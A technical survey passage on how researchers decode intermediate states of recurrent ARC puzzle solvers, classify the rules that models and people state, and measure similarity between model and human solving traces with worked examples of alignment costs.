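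*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which needs no trial update. TRM has a single small network and two states. The state *y* holds the current answer, and *z* is a latent state that can't be read directly as a grid. The network updates *z* six times using the puzzle, the current answer and the old *z*, then uses the result to update *y* once. It runs this sequence three times before each check of the answer during training. To read the current answer, a researcher passes *y* through the output layer and takes the highest-scoring symbol for each cell.

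Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's slow state is a draft answer, and that Wang and colleagues' description of it as a high-level planner is unnecessary. Decoding both of HRM's states on a Sudoku supports this. The slow state gives a filled-in grid that matches the solution, while the fast state gives a grid with gaps and repeated digits, including two 5s and two 4s in the top row. The fast state is still useful, since TRM's accuracy on hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when Jolicoeur-Martineau removed its counterpart there and made one state do both jobs. This suggests that decoded grids show a series of draft answers, but that much of the computation behind them happens in a state the output layer cannot decode.

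*LoopViT* (Shu, Qiu et al., 2026) treats the puzzle as an image and applies one block of layers repeatedly to a single state, adding a signal at each pass that marks the number of passes so far. The output layer can turn the state into a grid after any pass. The largest version has 18 million parameters and scores 65.8% on ARC-AGI-1.

LoopViT also uses its decoded predictions to decide when to stop. For each cell, the output layer gives a probability for every colour, and the model calculates the *entropy* of these probabilities, which is zero when one colour is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. It stops once the average entropy over all cells is below 0.05. Shu and colleagues describe the falling entropy as the answer "crystallizing", but the average can be this low while some cells are still undecided. On a 20×20 grid, 28 cells could be split evenly between two colours and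 the average would still be under the threshold if the other 372 had zero entropy.

### What HRM's authors saw

Wang and colleagues used their decoded grids to describe how HRM solves each kind of puzzle. In the maze, the model appears to explore several paths at once, drop the blocked or inefficient ones, sketch a route and then refine it. The Sudoku steps resemble depth-first search, in which a solver follows one guess until it reaches a dead end, then backtracks. On ARC, the model makes small adjustments that steadily improve the grid, which Wang and colleagues compare to hill-climbing.

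These were visual impressions from selected examples. The published figure shows one puzzle of each kind, and Wang and colleagues say that a definitive account of the algorithm was beyond their scope. They did not measure how often each pattern occurred or how people solve the same puzzles. The ARC example comes from ARC-AGI-2, where HRM scored 5%, so steady progress to the right answer can hardly be typical of its attempts.

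Each pattern also has a more ordinary explanation. The output layer scores every maze cell separately, so if two routes score similarly, the model may mark cells on both as part of the path. The picture would then show uncertainty about one answer rather than a search along two paths. In Sudoku, a digit that appears, breaks a rule and disappears fits depth-first search, but it also fits a process that repeatedly repairs cells that look wrong. Depth-first search more specifically predicts that after a dead end, the grid should return to how it was before the last guess. Counting how often this happens would be a simple check. Later tests of HRM have examined its states more directly.

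In Shu and colleagues' LoopViT, attention, the weighting that controls which parts of the input affect each other, starts broad and then concentrates on a few places. They write that this mirrors human reasoning, but they don't compare it with human data either.

### When the solver learns the rule

The ARC traces are also limited by how these models learn a puzzle. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that when HRM solves a test input, it receives the test grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, but not the puzzle's demonstration pairs. It has already learned which transformation goes with which code from the demonstration pairs in its training data.

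TRM needs the code too. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct code with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. LoopViT also learns the rule before it starts on the test grid, by training further on each puzzle's demonstration pairs.

The decoded grids begin after the solver has learned whatever rule it will use, so they can show how it applies the rule but not the hypotheses it went through to find it. Human drawing logs have much the same limitation, so matching the two would mostly compare ways of drawing an answer. To see how a recurrent solver finds a rule, researchers would have to decode its answers at successive points in training.

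ARC Prize also tested which parts of HRM matter. When a standard transformer with the same number of parameters replaced the two-module design, it came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The outer loop, which feeds one segment's result into the next, mattered much more. Going from one segment to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it.

Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with 16 segments but limited to one at test time beat a model trained with one segment by more than 15 points. Extra segments at test time added less.

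Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar when they decoded a public version of TRM after each recursion step. Accuracy on 400 ARC puzzles rose from 38.25% after the first step to 40.50% after the fourth, a net gain of nine puzzles. The first decoded answer is therefore probably already correct on most of the puzzles that TRM gets right, which leaves little revision to compare with a person's. Sudoku may provide more revision to study, because Wang and colleagues found that extra computing at test time helped HRM considerably on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC.

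### Choices that change the decoded trace

Two researchers can get different traces from the same run if they decode at different timesteps. With four timesteps in each of 16 segments, HRM yields 64 grids if decoded at every timestep and 16 if decoded only at the end of each segment. The shorter trace is closer to what the model learned to produce, but it may skip the moment when the answer appears. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses this timing as evidence in a study of sequential arithmetic. If the correct intermediate value becomes readable gradually, the model may be working through the steps, whereas a value that is readable unusually early suggests a shortcut.

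The output layer may also never have learned to decode unfinished states. The *logit lens* applies a model's own output layer to such a state. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that this effectively assumes the remaining layers would add nothing. If they would add something, a garbled grid may reflect a poor match between state and decoder, and the model may have a clear answer in another form. An alternative, the *tuned lens*, trains a small translator for each layer to predict the model's final output.

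A more powerful decoder usually gives a cleaner grid, but it may do some of the solving itself. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decodes each state of Huginn, a recurrent language model, either with the output layer alone or by first running two blocks that the model normally runs only at the end. HRM's trial update resembles the second method because it adds a step of trained computation before the output.

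LoopViT's results partly test whether decoding an early state gives a meaningful answer. The training loss applies only to the final pass, so the output layer isn't directly trained to decode earlier states. Yet in a small version of the model, 83.33% of the answers that met the stopping rule at the fifth pass were correct, compared with 45.80% of those that took all eight, so the layer can evidently decode some early states well. But the model was already confident in those states, and the early states of harder puzzles may be much less readable.

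Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the probabilities or only the top answer. Top answers are easier to compare with a person's grid, which has one colour per cell, but they can exaggerate small shifts and hide large ones. Suppose a cell goes from 51% red and 49% blue to 49% red and 51% blue. The top answer changes, though the probabilities have barely moved. If the cell instead goes from 99% red to 55% red, the top answer is still red, even though the model has become much less certain.

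*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that averaging probabilities across puzzles and then finding the peak can give a different result from finding each puzzle's peak and averaging those. If the correct value has a probability of 100% at pass two on one puzzle and at pass five on another, and zero at all other passes, the first method gives a peak of 50% and the second gives 100%. The paper also warns that the model may not use a value that can be decoded from its states, so it combines decoding with interventions on those states.

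### A thousand runs and one answer

Even careful decoding of one run may not explain the scored answer. HRM and TRM attempt about a thousand transformed versions of each ARC puzzle, with the grid rotated, flipped or shifted, or the colours swapped. They then undo the transformation on each answer and count how often each grid appears. HRM submits the two most common grids. Each puzzle therefore produces about a thousand traces, some of which end in a grid that differs from the submitted answer.

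A researcher could take a vote at every step, as Roye-Azar and colleagues did for their accuracy figures. This works for measuring accuracy, but the sequence of winning grids may not match any run. Suppose 400 runs have grid A after the first step, 350 have B and 250 have C. If all the C runs switch to B at the next step, the winning grid changes from A to B, although no run made that change.

Another option is to use only runs that ended in the winning answer. This keeps real traces, but selecting them by outcome makes the model look more consistent than it was.

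The simplest option is to run the original puzzle once and decode that run. This also matches the human data most closely, because a person sees the puzzle in one orientation and one set of colours. However, a single run was less accurate for TRM, which solved 29.25% of the 400 puzzles this way and 40.00% with voting, a difference of 43 puzzles. A researcher studying how TRM solved those 43 may have to accept that the correct answers came from the vote.

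## Comparing the rules that models and people state

A model that answers in text can state a rule, and so can a person, whereas a vote over a thousand runs produces no single rule to examine. Stated rules are probably the easiest part of a trace to compare, because both models and people give a sentence or two about how the output follows from the input.

Researchers ask each solver for a rule along with its answer and check the rule against the demonstration pairs. Annotators then sort the rules into three classes. A rule is *incorrect* if it fails on any pair. A rule that fits them all is *correct-intended* if it uses the designer's idea and *correct-unintended* otherwise. Several annotators should label the same sample separately to show how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

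Annotators therefore need to know what that idea was. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that ARC-like collections generally supply the right outputs without the rules behind them. ConceptARC is more suitable because its designers could provide the rules. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell built it around 16 simple concepts, such as sameness or inside and outside (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023). Each concept has ten puzzles with three test inputs each. Beger and colleagues count every test input as a task, which makes 480 tasks but only 160 sets of demonstrations.

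### Four rules for one stack

The stack puzzle from the first section, where the solver must remove the top and bottom objects, comes from ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues quote one person's rule for it and one rule from each of three models, which received the grids as digits.

| Solver | Stated rule | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only" | Correct-intended |
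| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep the rest | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

The first two rules express the same idea in different words. Gemini's and o3's rules are also similar, since both select objects by size, but o3's is classed differently because it fails on at least one demonstration. The scheme doesn't record how badly a rule fails, so a rule that fits two of three demonstrations gets the same label as one that fits none.

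### What the ConceptARC study found

Beger and colleagues gave each model one attempt at every task as text and one as images, and asked for the rule and the grid in the same reply. In the main comparison, the models had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python. The human answers came from the study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which people saw pictures and drew their answers. People got 73% of the grids right on the first attempt.

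The last column below gives the share of all 480 tasks on which the solver stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The text figures in that column can be calculated from the published breakdown.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Intended rule, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 27% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 28% | 46% |
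| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 19% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 30% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 21% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 39% | 14.4% |
| People, images | 73% | 7% | At least 54% |

With text input, o3's grid accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. About half of o3's lead came from correct grids for which it stated an unintended rule. The rest came from o3 applying the intended rule more reliably, since Claude often stated it and then returned a wrong grid. Some of those grids were wrong only in format, and accepting other formats would raise Claude's accuracy to 59.2%.

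More than half of o3's wrong text grids (52%) came with a correct-unintended rule, as Gemini's did on the stack.

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. For o3, the rates were 40.0% and 29.2%, and only about half of the intended rules it stated came with a correct grid. The models often misjudged the grid's size or placed objects slightly wrong, and annotators saw such visual errors in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's. Grid accuracy alone therefore understates how often the models found the intended rule from images, but overstates it for o3 and Gemini on text.

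Beger and colleagues also checked whether each model's rule described the grid it returned. It did in 92% to 98% of text answers and 94% to 97% of image answers. They take this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. As with shared mistakes, a match is better evidence when the grid is wrong, but showing that a model used its stated rule would require intervening on its steps.

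In 6% to 9% of the models' correct text answers, the grid is right but the stated rule is wrong, which is a reason for caution. Programs rarely get the test right without fitting the demonstrations. In *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, and at most two programs in each pass through the set did this. So when a model's written rule fails on the demonstrations but its grid is right, the model may have used a better rule than the one it wrote down. It may also have been lucky, especially on ConceptARC, where some tasks allow only a couple of plausible outputs.

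### How far the labels can be trusted

In the main study, one annotator classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreement. To measure reliability, four annotators separately labelled 192 rules, one from each model and one from a person for each of 48 test cases. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the labels on average, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

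```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Based on the two figures, the annotators would have agreed on about 49% of the rules by chance. They therefore achieved 70% of the possible improvement over chance, a level of agreement that Beger and colleagues call substantial.

That is good enough to support a difference as large as 27% against 7%, but it supports the 7% itself less well. If annotators mislabel even one intended rule in twenty, mistakes could account for much of the 7% for people. Annotators could also have guessed whether a person or a model wrote many of the rules, because models tend to write about cells, rows and values where people write about shapes and objects. Their expectations might then have influenced how they labeled borderline cases.

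A model's labels also vary between runs. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test cases, presented as text, without Python. The overall rates were stable, but only 54% to 56% of cases received the same label all three times. They conclude that the results describe general patterns, not a fixed strategy for a given model on a given task. One run, for example, isn't enough evidence that Gemini solves the stack puzzle by sorting.

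### Whether people and models had the same test

People saw coloured pictures, while the models in the text condition received digits. People given digits might use the same shortcuts as the models, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that earlier claims about humanlike reasoning in models relied on scores from the same digit format, and that they are questioning the inference from a high score to a humanlike ability.

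This is a fair reply to those claims, but it doesn't settle whether models and people differ when they see the same thing. The image results are more helpful. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its correct grids rested on unintended or incorrect rules, slightly more than when it worked from text. So digits can't be the whole explanation, although o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, and the image instructions also described answers as digits. Claude and Gemini each got only about 30 image grids right, too few for firm conclusions.

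Some of the unintended rules don't involve digits. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. A person could apply that rule to a picture but would be unlikely to think of it.

In a separate test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% on ARC-AGI-1 in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, with smaller drops on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest the model has overfitted to the usual digits. The drop fits that explanation, but rows of punctuation may also be harder for the model to process. The researchers didn't examine any rules in this test.

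The human data have larger gaps. Annotators could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, because the rules were unclear or didn't answer the question. Excluding these raises the human share of unintended or incorrect rules from 7% to 9%. If every unclassified response reflected an unintended or incorrect rule, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many people who wrote something vague presumably understood a simple puzzle, but the data can't rule out an intermediate share.

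Moskvichev and colleagues asked participants for a rule only after a correct answer, so there are no human rules for wrong grids. They also excluded 55 of their 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, a filter not applied to the models. The exclusion was sensible for measuring accuracy but probably makes people look more articulate than they are.

### Working out the rule behind a wrong answer

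When people don't state a rule, researchers can try to infer one from what they drew. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this for the wrong answers in H-ARC in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. For each puzzle, they started with a program that implements the intended rule. A language model was given the wrong grid and proposed changes to at most eight lines of the program. A computer kept any changed version that reproduced the grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids.

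In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd one out red and the other shapes blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two demonstrations but fails on the third.

The method found a program for 49% of the human errors. Of these errors, 1.7% matched a rule that fits all the demonstrations, and about 21% matched a rule that fits some of them. On the 56 puzzles where people and all the tested models made errors, the share of rules that fit every demonstration was 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7% for the more accurate Qwen3.5-27B.

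These numbers are far below the 52% of o3's wrong text grids on ConceptARC that came with a correct-unintended rule. The puzzles and models differ, but the method also partly explains the gap. It searches only near the intended program and can't add steps to it, so it would often miss an elaborate rule such as Gemini's sorting. The human figure suggests that people's wrong answers seldom come from a valid alternative rule in the half of errors that the method can explain, but it provides little evidence about the other half.

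### Testing two rules on new inputs

Annotators have to decide whether two differently worded rules are equivalent, and a computer can do part of this work. The researcher writes both rules as programs and runs them on new inputs, looking for one where the outputs differ. A single such input proves that the rules are different. If the outputs all match, the rules may still differ on inputs that weren't tested.

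The three stacks below are invented, and each contains four objects. The numbers are the objects' sizes in cells, from top to bottom.

| Stack | Top and bottom | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 6, 2 | Both 2s | Both 2s | Both 2s |
| 2, 5, 6, 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 5, 2, 3, 6 | 5 and 6 | 2 and 3 | 2 |

All the rules give the same result on the first stack, and only o3's differs on the second. On the third, o3's rule, Gemini's rule and the intended rule all give different results because the smallest objects are no longer at the ends. If four objects of different sizes are stacked in random order, the two smallest are at the ends one time in six, so most random stacks would separate Gemini's rule from the intended one. The person's and Claude's rules agree on every stack in the table, but they might differ on an object made of two colours if Claude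 counts each colour as its own region.

Two rules that rarely disagree take more inputs to tell apart. If they disagree on a share *d* of possible inputs, the chance that they agree on all of *n* random inputs is (1 − *d*)^*n*. With *d* = 1% and 300 inputs, this chance is about 5%.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five models write their rules for the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles as Python programs, then ran each program on the original examples, about 250 stored new ones and 50 fresh ones. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 87.6% of the original tests, but only 66.8% of its programs passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.1% on grids and 79.2% on programs. The models gave the grids and the programs in separate conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that a particular grid came from a faulty rule. For 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4's program had passed, it also passed on up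 to 10,000 more inputs.

The new inputs have to stay reasonably close to the demonstrations. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is 3×3 with one grey cell per row, and the grey cell's position determines the row's colour. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote programs that produce new examples and deliberately loosened limits such as the 3×3 size. His program for this puzzle allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and uses the region that contains the odd cell. A solver who saw only 3×3 grids had little reason to infer the rule about regions. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on these broader examples, accuracy fell to about 3%. Almost none of that drop can count as evidence that the models' programs followed unintended rules.

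Tests that stay too close to the demonstrations cause the opposite problem. If all the demonstrations happen to have the smallest objects at the ends and the generator copies that pattern, Gemini's rule will pass every test. The researcher has to find the coincidence that the unintended rule depends on and remove it without changing the rest of the puzzle. Random sampling won't reliably do this.

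The generators also need checking. *ARC-GEN* (2025) reports that nearly a third of the generators in an earlier collection, BARC, produced incorrect results.

### What automated judges can do

A computer can reliably check whether a program fits the demonstrations and whether two programs give the same outputs, but fitting the demonstrations is only weak evidence that a program captures the intended rule. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found programs that fitted every demonstration for 106 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, yet their best program-writing method solved only 68. They also trained a classifier to choose the most promising program. It ranked programs well on other puzzles, but made no real difference to the number of tasks solved when applied to the variants that their search produced.

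Classifying rules by the idea behind them is harder, and Beger and colleagues know of no algorithm that does it usefully. The closest attempt with measured accuracy is by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, who used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort faulty programs by type of error. It chose the right type for 85.1% of 148 programs with known errors. Repeat runs showed about 95% agreement, so running it again would not reveal most of its mistakes.

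The judge's classifications also depended on how a program was written. Suppose the task is to grow single cells into 3×3 squares of a new colour, and someone leaves the centre cell in its old colour. One program can produce this error by recolouring only the background cells, and another by drawing a ring and omitting the step that fills it. The judge put the two in different categories. When the search recovered a differently written program with the same effect, the judge identified the original error only 57.3% of the time. This is a serious weakness for comparing people with models, because they routinely describe the same rule in different words.

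Models can also misread the answer they are judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a Claude Opus critic that worked out the right rule for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and predicted one row exactly as the other model had written it. The critic then misread the other model's row as containing a 7 and kept its objection after seeing the row again. Comparing the two grids with code would have avoided this error.

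Models have particular difficulty rejecting wrong answers from people. In tests by Beger, Yi and Mitchell on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, models accepted between 8% (GPT-5.4) and 31% (MiniMax M2.5) of these answers as following the rule. On 50 new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71%. Some of these answers may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations, in which case accepting them is defensible.

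For now, it makes sense to use code for running and matching, and people for judging which idea a rule uses. Those people still have to decide what counts as intended. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built *ARCANA*, a set of ARC-style puzzles based on real-world objects and events, and when several rules fit a puzzle, they choose the one most natural to people. A benchmark built this way will tend to favour people in any count of intended rules. In one of the puzzles, grids represent a planet sweeping out equal areas as it orbits the Sun, but a solver can also get the answer by noticing that the purple area stays the same size. Only one of six people solved it. An annotator could reasonably call the purple-area rule intended or unintended, depending on whether they consider the planet part of the idea.

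### Applying the method to each revision

A trace can contain several rules before the final one. Suppose a model working on the stack puzzle first proposes o3's rule, then Gemini's, then the intended one. Recording only the final rule would make the model look the same as a person who saw the answer at once. Labelling each rule gives the sequence incorrect, correct-unintended, correct-intended.

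To do this, the researcher chooses a set of new inputs before looking at the trace, then runs every version on the demonstrations and that set. A version counts as a new hypothesis only if it changes at least one output. On the invented stacks, moving from o3's rule to Gemini's changes two outputs, and from Gemini's to the intended rule changes one. Rewording the final rule changes none, so it doesn't count as a revision. Annotators then need to label only the versions that behave differently, preferably in shuffled order so that the final rule doesn't influence how they read the earlier ones.

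The middle step of this example also shows a limitation of refinement loops that stop once a rule fits every demonstration. Such a loop would have stopped at Gemini's rule and never reached the intended one. Its trace would still look like steady progress because the number of fitted examples would rise to the maximum.

The human records contain far fewer rules than the model traces. ConceptARC has one rule per solved task, and H-ARC has at most two per person for each puzzle, the first written after the first submission. A fair comparison would therefore use only the rules the model states at the same points, when it first commits to a complete answer and when it finishes, even if its trace contains dozens of others.

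## Comparing sequences of intermediate states

A recurrent solver never outputs a rule for annotators to label, but it does produce a series of decoded grids. A researcher can replay a person's drawing log as a series of grids too, then measure how similar the two series are. The choice of measure matters because the same two series can look identical on one measure and very different on another.

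For example, in an invented puzzle, the input is a row of six cells, 100001, and the correct output is 233332. The solver has to change the two end cells from 1 to 2 and fill the four middle cells with 3. Two people and two models solve it correctly.

| Solver | States after the input |
|---|---|
| Person P | 133331, 233332 |
| Person Q | 200002, 233332 |
| Model A | 133001, 133331, 233332 |
| Model B | 200002, 233002, 233332 |

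P and model A fill the middle first, while Q and model B start with the ends. A good measure should pair A with P and B with Q.

### Overlap and progress

The simplest measure is the *Jaccard similarity* that Ahn and colleagues used for CogARC. For two sets of edits E and F, it is the number of edits they share divided by the number that appear in either:

```
J(E, F) = |E ∩ F| / |E ∪ F|
```

All four solvers make the same six edits, so the Jaccard similarity J is 1 for every pair, including P and Q, who work in opposite orders. If model A had also briefly painted an end cell 5, its set would contain seven edits and its similarity to P would drop to 6/7, or 0.86. So when two solvers reach the same correct grid, J mostly reflects stray edits.

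A researcher can apply the same formula to the intermediate grids. A and P pass through two different grids between them and share one, which gives 0.5, while A and Q share none. This gives the right pairing because a grid contains some information about order. For example, the only way to reach 133331 is to fill the middle before changing the ends. But the measure counts only exact matches. If P had left one middle cell until later and passed through 133301, A and P would share no grids, although both of A's intermediate grids would differ from P's by only one cell.

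The number of grids that recur across a group also depends on the number of traces, since each extra trace is another chance for a grid to recur. Kim and colleagues report 25.5 traces per puzzle in ARCTraj and 19.8 in H-ARC, which may explain a little of ARCTraj's higher overlap, in addition to the differences between the editors. Drawing the same number of traces from each dataset would remove this problem.

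The third measure, which also appears in the CogARC study, is the distance to the final grid after each step:

```
d(t) = number of cells in which the grid after step t differs from the final grid
```

P's distances, beginning with the input, are 6, 2, 0, and Q's are 6, 4, 0. Models A and B both have 6, 4, 2, 0. The distance curve jumps up when someone erases their work and starts over. But it doesn't show which part of the task is left to do, so it can't distinguish A from B, even though they have no intermediate grid in common.

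Ahn and colleagues calculate this curve with the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. This distance can be much smaller than the number of wrong cells. The rows 121212 and 212121 differ in all six cells, but their Levenshtein distance is 2, because deleting the first 1 and adding a 1 at the end turns the first row into the second. A pattern drawn one cell out of place could therefore look almost finished, so counting mismatched cells is safer when the grids are the same size.

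### Keeping the order but not the pace

A stricter measure would compare the grids in order, cell by cell. Pairing states by position doesn't work here, because model A has three states after the input and P has two. Even if the sequences were equally long, there is no reason to expect one pass through a network to correspond to one mouse click.

*Monotone alignment* avoids this by matching each model state to one of the person's states. The model can stay on the same human state for several steps, but it can never go back to an earlier one. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TraceViT*, set out a version for ARC grids. Number the person's states from 0 to K, where 0 is the input and K the output, and the model's states from 1 to N. The entry C(t, k) in the *cost matrix* is the cost of matching model state t to human state k. With mismatched cells as the cost, the matrix for model A and person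 P is:

| Model A's state | Against 100001 (k = 0) | Against 133331 (k = 1) | Against 233332 (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133001 (t = 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 133331 (t = 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 233332 (t = 3) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

An alignment path starts with both solvers at the input. At each model step it either stays on the current human state or advances by one, and it has to finish on the output. Its cost is the sum of the entries it passes through. Model A has three steps and the path must advance on two of them, so there are three paths:

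- Stay on the input, then advance twice: 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.
- Advance to 133331, stay there, then advance: 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.
- Advance twice, then stay on the output: 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.

The *alignment cost* is the cost of the cheapest path, which is 2.

Listing every path soon becomes impractical. The number of paths is the number of ways to choose K advances from N steps, which is about 30 million for 30 model states and 10 human ones. But a path that matches model state t to human state k must have been at either k or k − 1 one step earlier. If V(t, k) is the cost of the cheapest path to that point, then:

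```
V(0, 0) = 0, and V(0, k) is infinite for k > 0
V(t, k) = C(t, k) + min{ V(t-1, k-1), V(t-1, k) }
alignment cost = V(N, K)
```

No state comes before the input, so V(t − 1, −1) also counts as infinite. For A and P, V(1, 0) and V(1, 1) are both 2. That gives V(2, 1) = 0 + 2 = 2 and V(2, 2) = 2 + 2 = 4. The last step adds 0 to the smaller of these, so V(3, 2) = 0 + 2 = 2, as before.

Repeating the calculation for every pair gives:

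| | Person P | Person Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 6 | 2 |

Alignment makes the right pairing, and it would tolerate a state that was one cell off. But the totals of 6 depend on the rule that the path can't skip states. Model A has no state like Q's 200002, yet the path must match at least one of A's states to it. If the path could skip that state, the total would fall from 6 to 4 plus whatever penalty the researcher set for skipping.

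This problem will often arise in real data. An average H-ARC trace has about 30 actions, while TraceViT decodes only six grids, so a path without skips couldn't cover the person's states. Liu and colleagues handle chains that are too long by adding a penalty of 0.3 for each skipped state, but that value applies to their own cost function, not to counts of cells. The alternatives are to reduce the human log to a few milestones first, or to swap the roles and match each human state to one of the model's.

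An older method, *dynamic time warping*, lets a state in either sequence match several in the other. It gives the same four costs in the example. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) uses it outside ARC to measure how closely software agents follow human demonstrations, scoring the states they visit and their actions separately.

*The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) points out that dynamic time warping is not a true distance. It can assign a value of zero to two different trajectories, and it can violate the triangle inequality. The zeros are mostly harmless here, since they arise when one solver stays on a grid for more steps than another. The triangle inequality matters more because, without it, A may be far from a third person even if A is close to P and P is close to that person. The researcher therefore has to compare every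 pair directly.

Flexible pacing also makes sequences look more alike. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compares dynamic time warping with step-by-step matching for 12 robot-control models. Warping raised the similarity scores by 1.2% for trajectories of 7 steps and by 34.1% for trajectories of 220 steps. The increase was similar for every model, so the scores predicted task success about equally well with or without warping. This may not hold for puzzle traces, so studies of them should report both scores where the trace lengths allow it.

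### The soft version

A hard minimum selects one path even when several are equally good, as two are for A and P. TraceViT replaces it with a *soft minimum*, which takes every path into account but gives cheap ones much more weight:

```
softmin{ s1, s2, ... } = -γ log( exp(-s1/γ) + exp(-s2/γ) + ... )
V(t, k) = C(t, k) + softmin{ V(t-1, k-1), V(t-1, k) }
```

The temperature γ controls how much higher-cost paths count. As γ approaches zero, the soft minimum approaches the hard one. At TraceViT's setting of 0.5, the two paths that cost 2 each receive 49.5% of the weight, and the path that costs 4 receives 0.9%. The soft cost is 1.65, which is lower than the cost of any single path because having two low-cost paths reduces it.

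This biases the comparison toward longer traces, which usually have more paths and would get a lower cost for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting the soft cost of a matrix of zeros, which depends only on the number of paths, and dividing by the number of model steps. The result is (1.65 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.73 for A and P, and 2.18 for A and Q.

TraceViT uses the alignment for training rather than evaluation, to push the model's six decoded grids towards a chain of milestones. The milestones don't come from people either. GPT-5.5 rewrote existing puzzle programs so that each step performed one action, and human reviewers checked samples of the results.

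Using alignment to score a model against people therefore extends the method and requires some changes. A soft minimum is useful in training because it is smooth, so small changes in the model's output always produce small changes in the loss. The hard minimum makes more sense for a score, because it is a whole number of cells that a reader can check by hand.

Human traces also contain steps that TraceViT's milestones exclude by design, such as backtracking and exploration. If someone draws half an answer, erases it and starts again, an alignment that can't skip states must match the erased part too. Researchers can remove abandoned attempts but should report how many they removed, because removing them makes people's solving look more direct than it was.

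Liu and colleagues calculate TraceViT's cost by averaging −log p over the grid, where p is the probability that the model gives to the milestone's colour in each cell. This is worth keeping because, unlike a count of mismatched cells, it treats growing confidence as movement towards the person's grid. For example, the cost of a red cell falls from 0.60 to 0.01 as the model's probability for red rises from 55% to 99%.

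### How close is close?

A distance of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart people are from each other. If a researcher records P after every second edit, P's trace will resemble model A's, and P will be 6 from Q, just as model A is. Model A is then no further from Q than another person is, so it would be a mistake to call it unlike a human because it differs from Q.

That mistake is easy to make when there is only one human trace. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with a single person on long puzzle games. The person solved everything, but in one game reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at levels, while the agents did so in 173 of 439. With only one player, we can't tell whether people in general reach dead ends that often or this person liked to experiment.

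A fair comparison needs a *human–human baseline*, which is the cost of each person's trace against everyone else's. It also needs a random-order baseline, because a solver that makes the right edits in a meaningless order will still resemble people to some extent. For the invented puzzle, we can compute this second baseline by making the six correct edits in random order and recording the grid after every second one. The two end edits can occupy 15 equally likely pairs of positions in the sequence, and the average cost over these is 4.5 against either person.

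Suppose ten people attempt the puzzle, five working like P and five like Q. The table compares the average cost against all ten people with the cost against the closest person.

| Solver | Average cost | Cost against the closest person |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten people, against the other nine | 4.2 | 2 |
| Model A or model B | 4.0 | 2 |
| Random order | 4.5 | 3.7 |

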